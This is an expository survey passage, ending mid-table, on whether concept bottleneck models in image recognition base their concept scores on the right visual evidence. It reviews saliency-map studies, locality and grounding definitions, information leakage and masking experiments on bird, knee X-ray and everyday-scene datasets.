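# Whether concept predictors in bottleneck models detect concepts from the right evidence

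## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what counts as the right evidence for a concept?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first predicts named concepts, such as "black wing" or "bone spur", from an input. It then predicts a label, such as a bird species or a grade of arthritis, from those concepts alone, which is why they are called the bottleneck. Researchers built models of this kind for face recognition and animal identification as early as 2009, but networks that go directly from image to label soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the design with modern networks and gave it its present name.

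In their notation, the concept predictor g maps an input x to k concept scores, and the label predictor f maps those scores to a label. The prediction is the composition of the two:

ŷ = f(g(x))

A male American goldfinch is a small yellow bird with black wings. To classify a photograph of one, Koh and colleagues first scale it to 299 by 299 pixels, which gives 268,203 numbers at three color values per pixel. Their concept predictor, an image network they retrained on birds, turns these numbers into 112 scores, one for each concept. A sigmoid function converts each score into a probability, perhaps 0.96 for "black wing", 0.98 for "yellow belly" and 0.03 for "red wing". For each of 200 species, the label predictor, a single linear layer, multiplies every concept score by a learned weight and adds up the products. The model predicts the species with the largest total.

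### Training

Both parts learn from examples that consist of an input x, its true concept labels c and its true label y. Write ℓ_c for the loss that penalizes wrong concept scores and ℓ_y for the loss that penalizes wrong labels. Koh and colleagues compare three schemes:

- Independent: g minimizes Σ ℓ_c(g(x), c), and f separately minimizes Σ ℓ_y(f(c), y).
- Sequential: g minimizes Σ ℓ_c(g(x), c), and f then minimizes Σ ℓ_y(f(g(x)), y) with g held fixed.
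- Joint: g and f together minimize Σ [ℓ_y(f(g(x)), y) + λ ℓ_c(g(x), c)].

The schemes differ in the inputs used to train the label predictor f and the losses used to train the concept predictor g. In independent training, f learns from true concept labels and receives predicted scores only when the model is in use. In sequential training, f learns from the predicted scores, including their errors. In joint training, the label loss also changes g, and the weight λ sets how strongly the concept labels constrain it.

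### Inspection and intervention

CBMs have two advantages besides accuracy. A user can inspect a decision by reading the concept scores that led to it, and can intervene by correcting a wrong score and letting f compute the label again. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artifact can overwrite that one value. Users can also intervene to explore "what if" questions. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) give the example of a black bird with a black beak. If a user changes only the model's value for the bird's size, from "medium" to "large", the label may change from crow to raven.

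Both uses assume that a score measures the concept it is named after. If the 0.96 for "black wing" came from the yellow of the bird's breast, a user who takes it as evidence about the wing is mistaken, even though the wing is black. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to interventions. A label predictor f trained on the model's own scores learns to use whatever those scores track. If the "curved beak" score tracks the species as a whole, f learns to treat it as evidence of species. A person who corrects that score after examining the beak then supplies a value with a different meaning. Independent training partly avoids this problem because f learns from the concept labels instead of the scores, but every score the user leaves uncorrected still rests on the wrong evidence.

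Koh and colleagues recognized that interventions depend on this alignment between scores and concepts, and they proposed estimating it by concept accuracy on images held back from training. They add in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still be accurate on the held-out images if those images are skewed in the same way as the training images.

### Birds and knees

Most tests of CBMs use Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr and had crowdworkers answer 28 questions about each bird. Each answer option (belly color has 15) is a yes-or-no attribute, for a total of 312, most of them about the color, pattern or shape of one part. Five workers per image also marked the position of each of 15 parts and whether it was visible, and the dataset records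 the median position. CUB is useful here largely because these keypoints let researchers compare where a concept score comes from with where the named part is.

The attribute labels are less reliable. Each image was described by only one crowdworker, who was not a birding expert and who rated their certainty from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definite). One worker might call a belly "red" where another would call it "rufous". Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wing". They then kept the 112 concepts present in at least ten species. Most later work uses these class-level labels, so a model that recognizes the species can predict every concept without examining the part of the bird it describes. The alternative is to keep the workers' original labels for each image.

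The other standard dataset comes from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients who have knee arthritis or are at risk of it. Koh and colleagues use 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, where each observation is one knee at one visit. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a measure of severity that they reduce to four levels. The ten concepts are graded rather than yes-or-no, and describe bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space at particular places in the knee. Radiologists assessed them for each X-ray, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels. However, the Initiative assessed most of these features only in patients who reached a certain grade in at least one knee at some visit, and the dataset as used sets them to zero for everyone else.

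On the knee task, models trained under all three schemes had slightly lower average error than an ordinary network. On the bird task, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24 percent of photographs and the joint model 19.9 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the ordinary network. Intervening on the knee task by supplying the true values of just two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

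Three variants of the CBM recur in the tests. Concept embedding models (CEMs), designed by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, represent each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". The label predictor receives a mixture of the two, weighted by the concept's predicted probability. *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduced probabilistic CBMs, which represent each concept by a distribution over vectors so that the model can output its uncertainty when an image is ambiguous. Label-free CBMs do not need human concept labels. In the version from *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), the language model GPT-3 lists the concepts, and CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text, supplies the values that the concept layer is trained to match.

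### The local region of a concept

To judge whether a score has the right basis, one needs to know which parts of the input bear on the concept. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give this a formal definition. Number the features of an input x from 1 to m; in a photograph, the features are pixel values. The local region of concept j in x is a set

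ℒ_j(x) ⊆ {1, …, m}

that is minimal among the sets of features that suffice to tell whether the concept is present. The region depends on the image as well as the concept, because the wing is in a different place in every photograph. Locality then requires that nothing outside the region affect the score:

g_j(x′) = g_j(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on ℒ_j(x)

In this definition, pixels "suffice" for a concept only if they show it, and correlating with it is not enough. If every bird with a yellow breast in some dataset had black wings, the breast pixels would predict "black wing" without showing one. Raman and colleagues plainly do not mean to count such pixels, since they hold that features outside the region have no effect on whether the concept is truly present. A minimal set is not always unique, because any of several patches of a plain black wing would do. In practice, researchers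 replace the exact set with a marked area, such as a circle around a CUB keypoint or a box around an object. When a branch hides the wing altogether, no pixels show its color, so no set meets the definition.

Using the rest of the bird to predict wing color could be seen as sensible, since a birdwatcher who cannot see the wing would also infer its color from the breast. Raman and colleagues grant that such predictors may be accurate, but argue that the score then no longer indicates the presence of the concept and becomes vulnerable to changes in features that should not matter. Their argument is convincing for a model chosen for its explanations, but would be much weaker for one that only has to name the species.

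### Accuracy, locality, grounding and leakage

Concept accuracy is how often a score, cut at a threshold such as 0.5, agrees with the concept label. The goldfinch's 0.96 for "black wing" counts as correct whatever produced it. On CUB, the joint model of Koh and colleagues gets about 97 percent of concept labels right. This is partly because absent concepts outnumber present ones by about nine to one on average, so a predictor that always predicted "absent" would be right roughly 90 percent of the time. But the bottleneck models also average 0.92 out of 1 on the F1 score, which gives no credit for correct absences, so their predictors do have real information about the labels. Neither measure shows where in the image that information comes from.

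Suppose the predictor for "black wing" has learned to use the yellow breast, because yellow-breasted birds in the training photographs mostly have black wings. The breast is then a proxy cue, a feature that occurs with the concept but isn't evidence that the concept is visible. Accuracy on goldfinches stays high, but if we recolor the breast blue and leave the wing alone, the score falls, which is a failure of locality. The suspicion that real CBMs behave like this goes back to *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021). Its saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a score, often fell outside the named part.

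Locality only rules out dependence on the wrong parts of the image, so a predictor that returned 0.5 for every photograph would satisfy it. Grounding also requires the score to depend on visual evidence for the named concept, which Saralajew and colleagues describe as evidence a person would recognize as that concept. The predictor must therefore use the right property as well as the right place. For example, a goldfinch's wing is black with pale bars. If barred wings in the training data are usually black, a predictor for "black wing" can learn to detect the bars and ignore the color. It then uses only pixels on the wing, and changes to the breast or background don't affect its score, but it would still report a black wing if the wing were painted brown with the bars left intact.

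Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, demonstrate this kind of error on handwritten digits, using an ordinary image classifier rather than a CBM. Each digit has its own color in the training images, and the pairing of digit and color changes in the test images. The classifier got 100 percent of the training images right but only 23 percent of the test images, so it had mostly learned color. When it mistook a zero for a nine because the zero had the color of the training nines, the saliency map still highlighted the pixels of the zero. The map located the right object but could not show which of its properties mattered. Saliency maps of concept predictors have the same limit, since color and shape occupy the same pixels. Changing the colors while keeping the shapes the same revealed the classifier's reliance on color.

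Locality and grounding differ most for global concepts. To tell whether a bird is large, one may need to see the whole bird and its surroundings for scale. The local region is then the entire image, ℒ_j(x) = {1, …, m}, so no features lie outside it and every predictor satisfies locality. Raman and colleagues therefore leave such concepts out of their study. Grounding can still fail for these concepts. A predictor of "large" that responded to open water, because many large birds in the data are seabirds, would pass any test of locality without measuring size.

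Leakage concerns what a score carries rather than where it comes from. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it through mutual information, written I(A; B), the amount that knowing A reveals about B. Let C_i be the true label of concept i, Ĉ_i the model's representation of it, and Y the species. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

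and inter-concept leakage when Ĉ_i reveals more about some other concept than C_i does. Graded scores make this easy. If the model gives "black wing" 0.91 for goldfinches and 0.97 for crows, both scores are correct, but the label predictor can tell the two species apart by the second decimal.

Rounding scores to 0 or 1 removes that channel, but rounded scores can still leak. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, hold that a CBM that learns its concepts independently of the label and rounds its scores cannot leak, by definition. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, were less sure, and a small calculation supports their doubt. Suppose two species are equally common, and one has black wings that are visible in 70 percent of its photographs while the other never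 has them. A label recording whether black wings are visible in each photograph carries about 0.49 bits of information about the species. A predictor that outputs 1 for every photograph of the black-winged species, whether or not the wings are visible, and 0 for every photograph of the other carries a full bit, so its scores leak by Espinosa Zarlenga's inequality even though they are all 0 or 1.

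Researchers disagree about whether leakage is a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the list of concepts omits something the task requires, a model may need some leakage to be accurate and to respond well to interventions. In any case, a measure of leakage cannot replace a test of grounding. A predictor could use only the yellow breast rather than the wing, and its rounded output could still match the "black wing" label on every photograph. That output would carry exactly the information in the label, so the predictor would have perfect concept accuracy and no leakage.

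## Where do saliency maps place the evidence for a concept?

The earliest tests for misplaced evidence in CBMs used saliency maps, which researchers had developed to explain class scores in ordinary classifiers, such as the score for "dog". To apply the technique to a CBM, researchers trace a single concept score, such as the 0.96 for "black wing", back to the image. This gives one map for each concept in each photograph. If the predictor detects the concept it is named for, the map for "black wing" should be brightest on the wing.

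### Two ways to make a map

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient of the score, which is how fast the score rises or falls as each pixel changes slightly. Gradients can mislead when the score is already near 1, because it then barely responds to small changes anywhere, even if repainting the whole wing would make it drop sharply.

Integrated Gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), deals with this by collecting gradients over a range of images. For one concept score it works as follows:

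1. Choose a baseline x′, an uninformative image (often a black one) for which the score is near zero.
2. Create a series of images that fade from the baseline into the photograph x.
3. In each of these images, compute the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel value.
4. Average the gradients for each pixel value, and multiply the average by the difference between that value in the photograph and in the baseline.

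With infinitely many steps, the contribution of feature i to the score g_j of concept j is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂g_j(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

The contributions add up to g_j(x) − g_j(x′), a property called completeness. If "black wing" scores 0.96 for the goldfinch and 0.06 for the baseline, the method divides 0.90 among the pixels. A map that assigns 0.60 to the breast and 0.15 to the wing suggests that the predictor relies mainly on the breast.

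Grad-CAM, from *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), starts from the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer describes the image as a coarse grid of cells, with many channels that each have a value in every cell. Write A_q(p) for the value of channel q in cell p. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the concept score with respect to each A_q(p) and averages it over the cells, which gives one weight w_q per channel. The value of the map in cell p is then

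S(p) = max(0, Σ_q w_q A_q(p))

and the last step enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The result is blurry. In ResNet-50, a common image network, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell stands for about 2 percent of the picture.

### The first pictures

Margeloiu and colleagues made such maps for joint and independent CBMs trained on CUB with the usual 112 class-level concepts. They used Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.

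The summary map for "wing pattern" averages the maps for CUB's separate concepts of solid, spotted and striped wings. In both models, it covered the entire bird, not just the wing. For "leg color", none of the three saliency methods highlighted the leg in either model. The independent model's concept predictor is trained without species labels, so the label loss cannot be the only cause of these results.

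Both models had predicted the displayed concepts correctly in every photograph, so wrong predictions can't explain the misplaced maps. But the photographs all came from the training set, and a network can get training images right by memorizing them. These maps could therefore look worse than maps of new photographs would.

Margeloiu and colleagues concluded from these examples that none of the concepts corresponded to anything meaningful in the image. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a handful of pictures, and they gave no count of how often the maps missed. They also wrote that existing saliency methods may be ill-equipped for studying concept bottlenecks.

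Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, repeated the analysis with a different image network and a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the concept score backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that produced it, until it reaches the pixels. Their CBMs got between 94.9 and 96.9 percent of concept labels right. The maps again mostly covered the whole bird, and the eye stood out most often, whatever the concept.

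Different concepts also often had nearly the same map. For a photograph of a Bewick's wren, the independent model scored "brown crown" at 0.9973 and "pointed wings" at 0.9980, and the two maps were hard to tell apart. When one concept was present and another absent, the maps sometimes had a similar outline with the signs reversed, so that pixels counting for the first concept counted against the second. The crown and the wings are different parts of the bird, so one map cannot be right for both. A shared map is more telling than a single misplaced one because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of where a wing begins.

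A few maps highlighted the right place. In a photograph of an elegant tern, one joint model's map for "dagger-shaped bill" highlighted the area a person would look at. Furby and colleagues warn that such a map could mislead someone who sees it alone, because the same pixels also stood out for other concepts in that photograph. In a picture of a Le Conte's sparrow, the models correctly predicted a bill shorter than the head even though the bill was not visible.

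Different concepts do not always share the same saliency map, however. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) fits concept classifiers to the internal activations of an already trained network, and its maps for different concepts were not interchangeable. Some maps for a concept about the bird's breast still highlighted pixels elsewhere on the bird.

### From pictures to scores

Pictures can't show how common the problem is, so later work measured it. Furby and colleagues took the brightest point of each map and measured its distance to the CUB keypoint for the named part. With LRP, the average distance was around 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide and high. With Integrated Gradients, it was about a third larger for most parts. A random point in such an image is on average 114 pixels from the center and 156 pixels from another random point. The brightest points were therefore somewhat closer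 to the part than random points would be, but this could also happen if the maps located only the bird and not the part.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the idea into a benchmark. Their concept trustworthiness score (CTS) draws a window of 90 by 90 pixels around the peak of the map and counts a hit if the annotated part lies inside it. Let I_j be the set of images that contain concept j, P_j(x) the annotated part in image x, and W_j(x) the window. For k concepts,

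CTS = (1/k) Σ_j (1/|I_j|) Σ_{x ∈ I_j} 1[P_j(x) ⊆ W_j(x)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The score is thus a hit rate for each concept, averaged over concepts. Huang and colleagues included only concepts about particular parts, and cropped every photograph to the bird so that all birds had a similar size. They made the maps with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, because it gave existing CBMs the best results.

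Those results were still low. The table shows the standard CBM built on eight image networks, known as backbones. The first five are convolutional networks and the last three are vision transformers.

| Backbone | CTS (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 22.6 | 77.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.1 | 79.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 18.9 | 79.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.6 | 78.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 26.2 | 80.4 |
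| DeiT-Ti | 13.7 | 78.3 |
| DeiT-S | 12.4 | 79.6 |
| Swin-S | 11.7 | 81.5 |

The backbone with the highest species accuracy has the lowest CTS. The scores are also close to what random peaks could achieve. At 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for these networks, the window covers 16 percent of the image, so a peak placed at random would score a hit up to 16 percent of the time. The convolutional networks score a little above that and the transformers slightly below it. Some of the transformers' deficit may come from the maps. Image patches in a transformer all exchange information with one another, so a peak in the last layer need not correspond to the same place in the photograph.

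Hard CBMs, which pass on rounded concept values instead of graded scores, did only slightly better, averaging 20.0 over the eight backbones against 18.9 for the standard CBM. Their scores ranged from 10.4 to 28.1. Post-hoc CBMs, which add concepts to an already trained network, ranged from 10.7 to 46.4. Huang and colleagues proposed both the score and a remedy, ProtoCBM, which predicts concepts from local patches.

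CTS values from different papers are not comparable. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, use the same window but count a hit whenever the window touches the annotated region, which makes large regions easy to hit. On PACO-LVIS, a dataset of everyday objects with outlined parts, their sequential CBM hit 34 percent of parts smaller than 1 percent of the image and 88 percent of parts larger than 20 percent. On CUB, the annotation is a single point, so the two rules are nearly equivalent. Yet their sequential and joint CBMs scored 56.2 and 53.1, more than twice what Huang and colleagues reported for any standard CBM. Yan, Feng and colleagues used a different backbone, labels for each image instead of each species, and plain Grad-CAM, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

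CTS also discards everything in the map except its peak. The energy pointing game (EPG) uses the whole map. It asks what share of the positive values falls inside the annotated region. If A⁺(p) is the map's value at pixel p with negative values set to zero, and M is the region, then

EPG = Σ_{p ∈ M} A⁺(p) / Σ_p A⁺(p)

A score of 1 means that all the positive weight lies on the part. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to six kinds of CBM, including the standard joint model and CEMs, all built on ResNet-50. Besides CUB, they used PartImageNet, with 40 concepts such as "quadruped head" and "car side mirror", and Pascal-Part, with 89 similar concepts. They repeated the measurement with Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a finer, pixel-level gradient map, and with Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel value by its gradient. The ranges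 below run from the lowest to the highest score among the six models.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy | EPG, Grad-CAM | EPG, Guided Grad-CAM | EPG, Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 95–96% (one model 72%) | 0.26–0.40 | 0.53–0.68 | 0.22–0.29 |
| PartImageNet | 98–99% | 0.11–0.17 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Pascal-Part | 96–97% (one model 77%) | 0.06–0.07 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.05–0.06 |

High concept accuracy doesn't guarantee a high EPG. On CUB, the standard CBM and the CEM differ by one percentage point in concept accuracy, but their EPG scores with Grad-CAM are 0.28 and 0.40.

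The low values on the other two datasets need careful interpretation because small parts produce low values even by chance. If a map has the same value at every pixel, its EPG equals the share of the image that the part covers. A car's side mirror covers on average 0.47 percent of the image in PartImageNet, so a uniform map would score 0.0047 on it. Across all concepts, the part sizes that Alshami and colleagues list average about 7 percent of the image in PartImageNet and 5 percent in Pascal-Part.

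Grad-CAM scores on PartImageNet are roughly twice the chance level, which is what a uniform map would get. On Pascal-Part they are barely above chance. This result is worse than it looks from the raw scores, because a map that only separated the object from the background should already beat chance.

Low EPG on tiny parts is partly due to Grad-CAM's coarse resolution. The side mirror fills less than a quarter of the cell that contains it, so the score could not exceed about 0.23 even if Grad-CAM put all its weight in that cell.

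The CUB scores are harder to interpret. Alshami and colleagues list mask sizes for whole birds, which cover 5 to 22 percent of the image depending on the species, so chance is well below the reported scores. But if the whole bird was also the target region, a score of 0.40 would mean that most of the map's weight lay outside the bird.

Alshami and colleagues also checked whether the highlighted regions look alike across photographs. They measured similarity using features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, on a scale where 1 means identical. The six models averaged 0.46 to 0.52 on CUB and 0.34 to 0.40 on Pascal-Part. The researchers interpret this as moderate consistency, and note that a map can be consistently wrong, for example by always covering the whole object.

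### Are the maps at fault?

Even if these measurements are accurate, the saliency maps may not show what evidence a CBM's concept predictors use. The predictor for "black wing" might use the wing even though the saliency method fails to show it.

Integrated Gradients can miss evidence that a concept predictor uses, depending on the choice of baseline. The method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by x_i − x′_i, the pixel's difference from the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, that difference is zero for a perfectly black wing, so the wing receives no credit for "black wing", however much the predictor relies on it. Margeloiu and colleagues used random noise as the baseline for their wing-pattern maps, which avoids this particular problem.

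The attributions also depend on the path from baseline to photograph. Suppose a predictor's score is the product of two numbers, one for how black the wing is and one for how yellow the breast is, both 0 in the baseline and 1 in the photograph. Integrated Gradients raises the two together and gives each half the credit. If we raised the wing first, the score would stay at 0 until the breast changed, and the breast would get all the credit. Both divisions satisfy completeness. Several sets of axioms single out the straight path that Integrated Gradients follows, but as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, each set fixes the path in advance, so the method still rests on an assumption.

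The ranking of models also depends on the saliency method. Alshami and colleagues ranked their six CBMs by EPG under each of the three methods. The average correlation between rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.16 on CUB, 0.62 on PartImageNet and 0.10 on Pascal-Part. On CUB, the Input×Gradient ranking was essentially unrelated to the other two. With only six models, and scores as close as 0.06 and 0.07 on Pascal-Part, some of this disagreement is noise. Even so, a slightly higher score under one saliency method is not a good reason to choose one CBM over another.

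The general finding that the maps localize concepts weakly is more reliable than the rankings. On PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, all three methods put less than a quarter of the weight on the named part. CUB is a partial exception, because Guided Grad-CAM puts more than half of the weight inside the region there, while the other two methods put at most 40 percent. LRP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients also produced maps that missed the part. All these methods work backwards through the same network, and most use gradients, so they could all be wrong in the same way, but no single flaw, such as a black baseline or a coarse grid, applies to them all.

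There is also direct evidence that a map can find the part when the model uses it. Yan and colleagues trained the same design with and without extra losses that reward evidence inside marked part regions. On CUB, the design's CTS was 98.4 with these losses and 17.8 without them. Mean average precision, which measures how well the scores separate images with a concept from images without it, hardly differed, at 32.0 and 32.8. Grad-CAM can therefore score nearly perfectly on this test, so using it does not make the low scores of other models inevitable. The comparison somewhat favors Grad-CAM, because for this design it displays the same quantity that the extra losses shape.

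A saliency map that highlights the wrong region is a good reason to doubt a concept predictor, especially when several methods agree or when concepts about different parts share one map. A map that highlights the right region is weaker evidence that the predictor is sound. Yan and colleagues note that the features at one location in a network may encode information from elsewhere in the image, so a peak on the wing can still carry information about the breast. The map also cannot separate the wing's color from its pattern, as with the colored digits of Stammer and colleagues. Each map covers only one image and one model, as *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) states explicitly.

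Saliency maps use the network's internal workings to estimate which pixels matter, without changing the photograph, and the estimate can be wrong. Testing whether the score for "black wing" depends on the wing requires changing the wing and checking whether the score changes.

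## What happens to a concept score when the named part is hidden?

Huang and colleagues give an example from a standard CBM trained on CUB. For one photograph, the model gives "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4 percent, and the saliency map for this concept is brightest on the bird's underside. When they remove the bird's head from the picture, the probability falls only to 82.7 percent.

The edit shows that the model can predict "grey forehead" in this photograph without the forehead. But this is only one photograph, and such a large edit could also change a score for reasons unrelated to the forehead.

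Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on ten groups of concepts, each describing one part of the bird. They set the part's pixels to zero and measured concept accuracy again for two versions of ProtoCBM, with and without the extra losses that align its internal features with the image. The two versions were about equally accurate on intact photographs, but the version with the extra losses became much less accurate when the part was hidden. A larger drop in accuracy is better here, because a predictor that relies on the part should fail without it.

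### Three measures of locality

Raman and colleagues propose three metrics for locality, which differ in how they change the image. To illustrate them with invented scores, suppose a CBM gives "black wing" a score of 0.96 for a photograph of a goldfinch.

Locality leakage is the largest change in a score that is possible without touching the concept's local region. For an image x and k concepts,

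leakage(x) = (1/k) Σ_j max |g_j(x′) − g_j(x)|, over every x′ that agrees with x on ℒ_j(x)

The maximum is taken over a set of images that includes some that look like noise outside the region. Raman and colleagues search for the worst image with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels outside the region in the direction that changes the score most. If the search finds a pattern around the goldfinch's wing that lowers "black wing" from 0.96 to 0.11, this concept contributes the difference, 0.85.

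Despite its name, locality leakage does not measure leakage of label information. Raman and colleagues found that it varied widely between shallow and deep networks, while two existing scores for how much predicted concepts reveal about one another barely differed.

Locality intervention replaces the photograph with another real one from the dataset X that has the same label c_j for the concept:

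intervention(x) = (1/k) Σ_j max |g_j(x′) − g_j(x)|, over every x′ in X with c_j(x′) = c_j(x)

Suppose the score furthest from 0.96 among all other photographs labeled "black wing" is 0.71, for a crow in poor light. The concept then contributes 0.25.

The formula for this metric lets the local region change along with the rest of the image, although Raman and colleagues present it as a test of changes outside that region. The crow's wing differs from the goldfinch's in shape, size, position and lighting, so a predictor that used only the wing could still give the two birds different scores. With class-level labels, the wing may even be hidden in the second photograph, and a predictor that gave the wing concept a low score for that reason would do very badly on this metric. A predictor that recognized the species and looked up its concepts could give every black-winged bird the same score and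 get a perfect 0. The metric therefore measures how consistent the scores are among images with the same label. It improves when the training images cover more combinations of concepts, but that is not direct evidence of better locality.

Locality masking covers one region at a time. Write M_i(x) for the image x with the local region of concept i painted over in a constant color, and S_j(x) for the set of concepts whose regions do not overlap that of concept j. Then

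relevant(x) = (1/k) Σ_j |g_j(M_j(x)) − g_j(x)|

irrelevant(x) = (1/k) Σ_j (1/|S_j(x)|) Σ_{i ∈ S_j(x)} |g_j(M_i(x)) − g_j(x)|

If painting over the goldfinch's wing lowers the "black wing" score from 0.96 to 0.90, the relevant effect is 0.06. If painting over the breast, head and tail gives scores of 0.51, 0.91 and 0.95, the changes are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.01, and the irrelevant effect is their average, 0.17. A predictor that respects locality and uses the named part should have a large relevant effect and an irrelevant effect near zero. This predictor's irrelevant effect is larger than its relevant effect, probably because it relies on the breast.

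The relevant effect is indispensable, because a predictor with a constant score would get a perfect 0 on all the other measures.

### Results on shapes, birds and everyday scenes

Raman and colleagues first used synthetic images with up to eight fixed locations, each containing a triangle or a square. Every location has two concepts, "is square" and "is triangle". The shapes are independent of one another, so a network cannot learn to predict one from the rest of the image.

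For CUB, they used the usual 112 concepts and blacked out all pixels within 0.3 image widths of a part's center, except those closer to another part. They also used COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. Its concepts were the presence of ten kinds of object, and each object's local region was the box around it. The table gives averages over three training runs. They measured locality leakage only on the synthetic images.

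| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | Locality leakage | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Standard CBM, 7 layers | 100.0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Synthetic | CEM | 100.0 | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Synthetic | Probabilistic CBM | 100.0 | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | Standard CBM, 7 layers | 67.1 | – | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 74.6 | – | 0.053 | 0.052 |
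| CUB | CEM | 68.1 | – | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | Probabilistic CBM | 68.2 | – | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Standard CBM, 7 layers | 83.9 | – | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 83.6 | – | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic CBM | 83.3 | – | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On the synthetic shapes, the standard CBM has the worst possible leakage. For every concept, the search found pixels outside the region that turn a confident "yes" into a confident "no", or the reverse. Yet its masking results are close to ideal. Suppose squares and triangles are equally common, and the mask removes all information about the shape, so that the predictor gives "is square" the same score p whichever shape is underneath. An accurate predictor's score then changes by 1 − p if the shape was a square and by p if it was a triangle, and the average change is

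½(1 − p) + ½p = ½

for any p. The measured 0.500 is therefore exactly what we would expect from a predictor that gets all its information from the right location. Masking the other shapes changes the scores by only 0.052.

CEMs and probabilistic CBMs have lower leakage than the standard CBM but much worse masking results. For the CEM, masking the right shape has an effect only 0.025 larger than masking a different one, compared with 0.448 for the standard CBM. Raman and colleagues recommend both variants where possible, partly because of their lower leakage, although their masking results on the synthetic images favor the standard CBM.

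On CUB, the gap between the effects of relevant and irrelevant masking nearly disappears for every model. Masking the belly affects concept predictions about the back and forehead as much as those about the belly. Filling the masks with average pixel values instead of black gives the same pattern. When Raman and colleagues mask the tail in one photograph, the predicted tail color does not change. They conclude that the model infers this color from the body or head.

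The size of these effects also depends on how common the concepts are. If a concept is present in a share q of the photographs, and an accurate predictor falls back on a score of p when the part is hidden, the average change is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

Roughly a fifth of the 112 concepts are present in a typical CUB photograph. With q = 0.2, a predictor that scores a concept as absent when its part is hidden (p = 0) would have a relevant effect of 0.20, the lowest possible for any p. One that outputs the concept's overall frequency instead (p = 0.2) would have a relevant effect of 0.32.

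All three CBMs trained on the concept labels fall short of that, with relevant effects of 0.113 for the standard CBM, 0.035 for the CEM and 0.008 for the probabilistic CBM. At least some of each score must therefore remain when the part is hidden. This calculation assumes scores close to 0 or 1, so it does not apply to the label-free CBM, which learns to match CLIP's values instead of yes-or-no labels. The standard CBM's irrelevant effect is also too high, at 0.107 when it should be near zero.

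The standard CBM does better on COCO, where hiding the named object changes the concept score about one and a half times as much as hiding another object. Raman and colleagues write that the probabilistic CBM has a larger gap there. Its ratio is larger, at three to one, but its difference is smaller, at 0.016 compared with 0.049 for the standard CBM. The CEM's two values on COCO are too close to tell apart, given how much they vary between training runs.

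Raman and colleagues also describe these effects as a loss of at most 15 percent in accuracy, but the effects are changes in score. Every score could move by 0.14 without any prediction crossing the threshold of 0.5, which would leave accuracy unchanged.

### Blurring the named part

Saralajew and colleagues ran a similar test on CUB with blur instead of black paint. They used only concepts labeled as present, so hiding the part should lower the score. For comparison, they blurred random areas and unrelated parts of the bird.

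The two models tested were a concept embedding model (CEM) and a model designed to be local. The local model compares each patch of 33 by 33 pixels with a learned pattern for the concept, and the concept score is the similarity of the best-matching patch. Both models learned from class-level labels.

| Model | Drop when the named part is blurred | Excess over a random mask | Excess over an unrelated part |
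|---|---|---|---|
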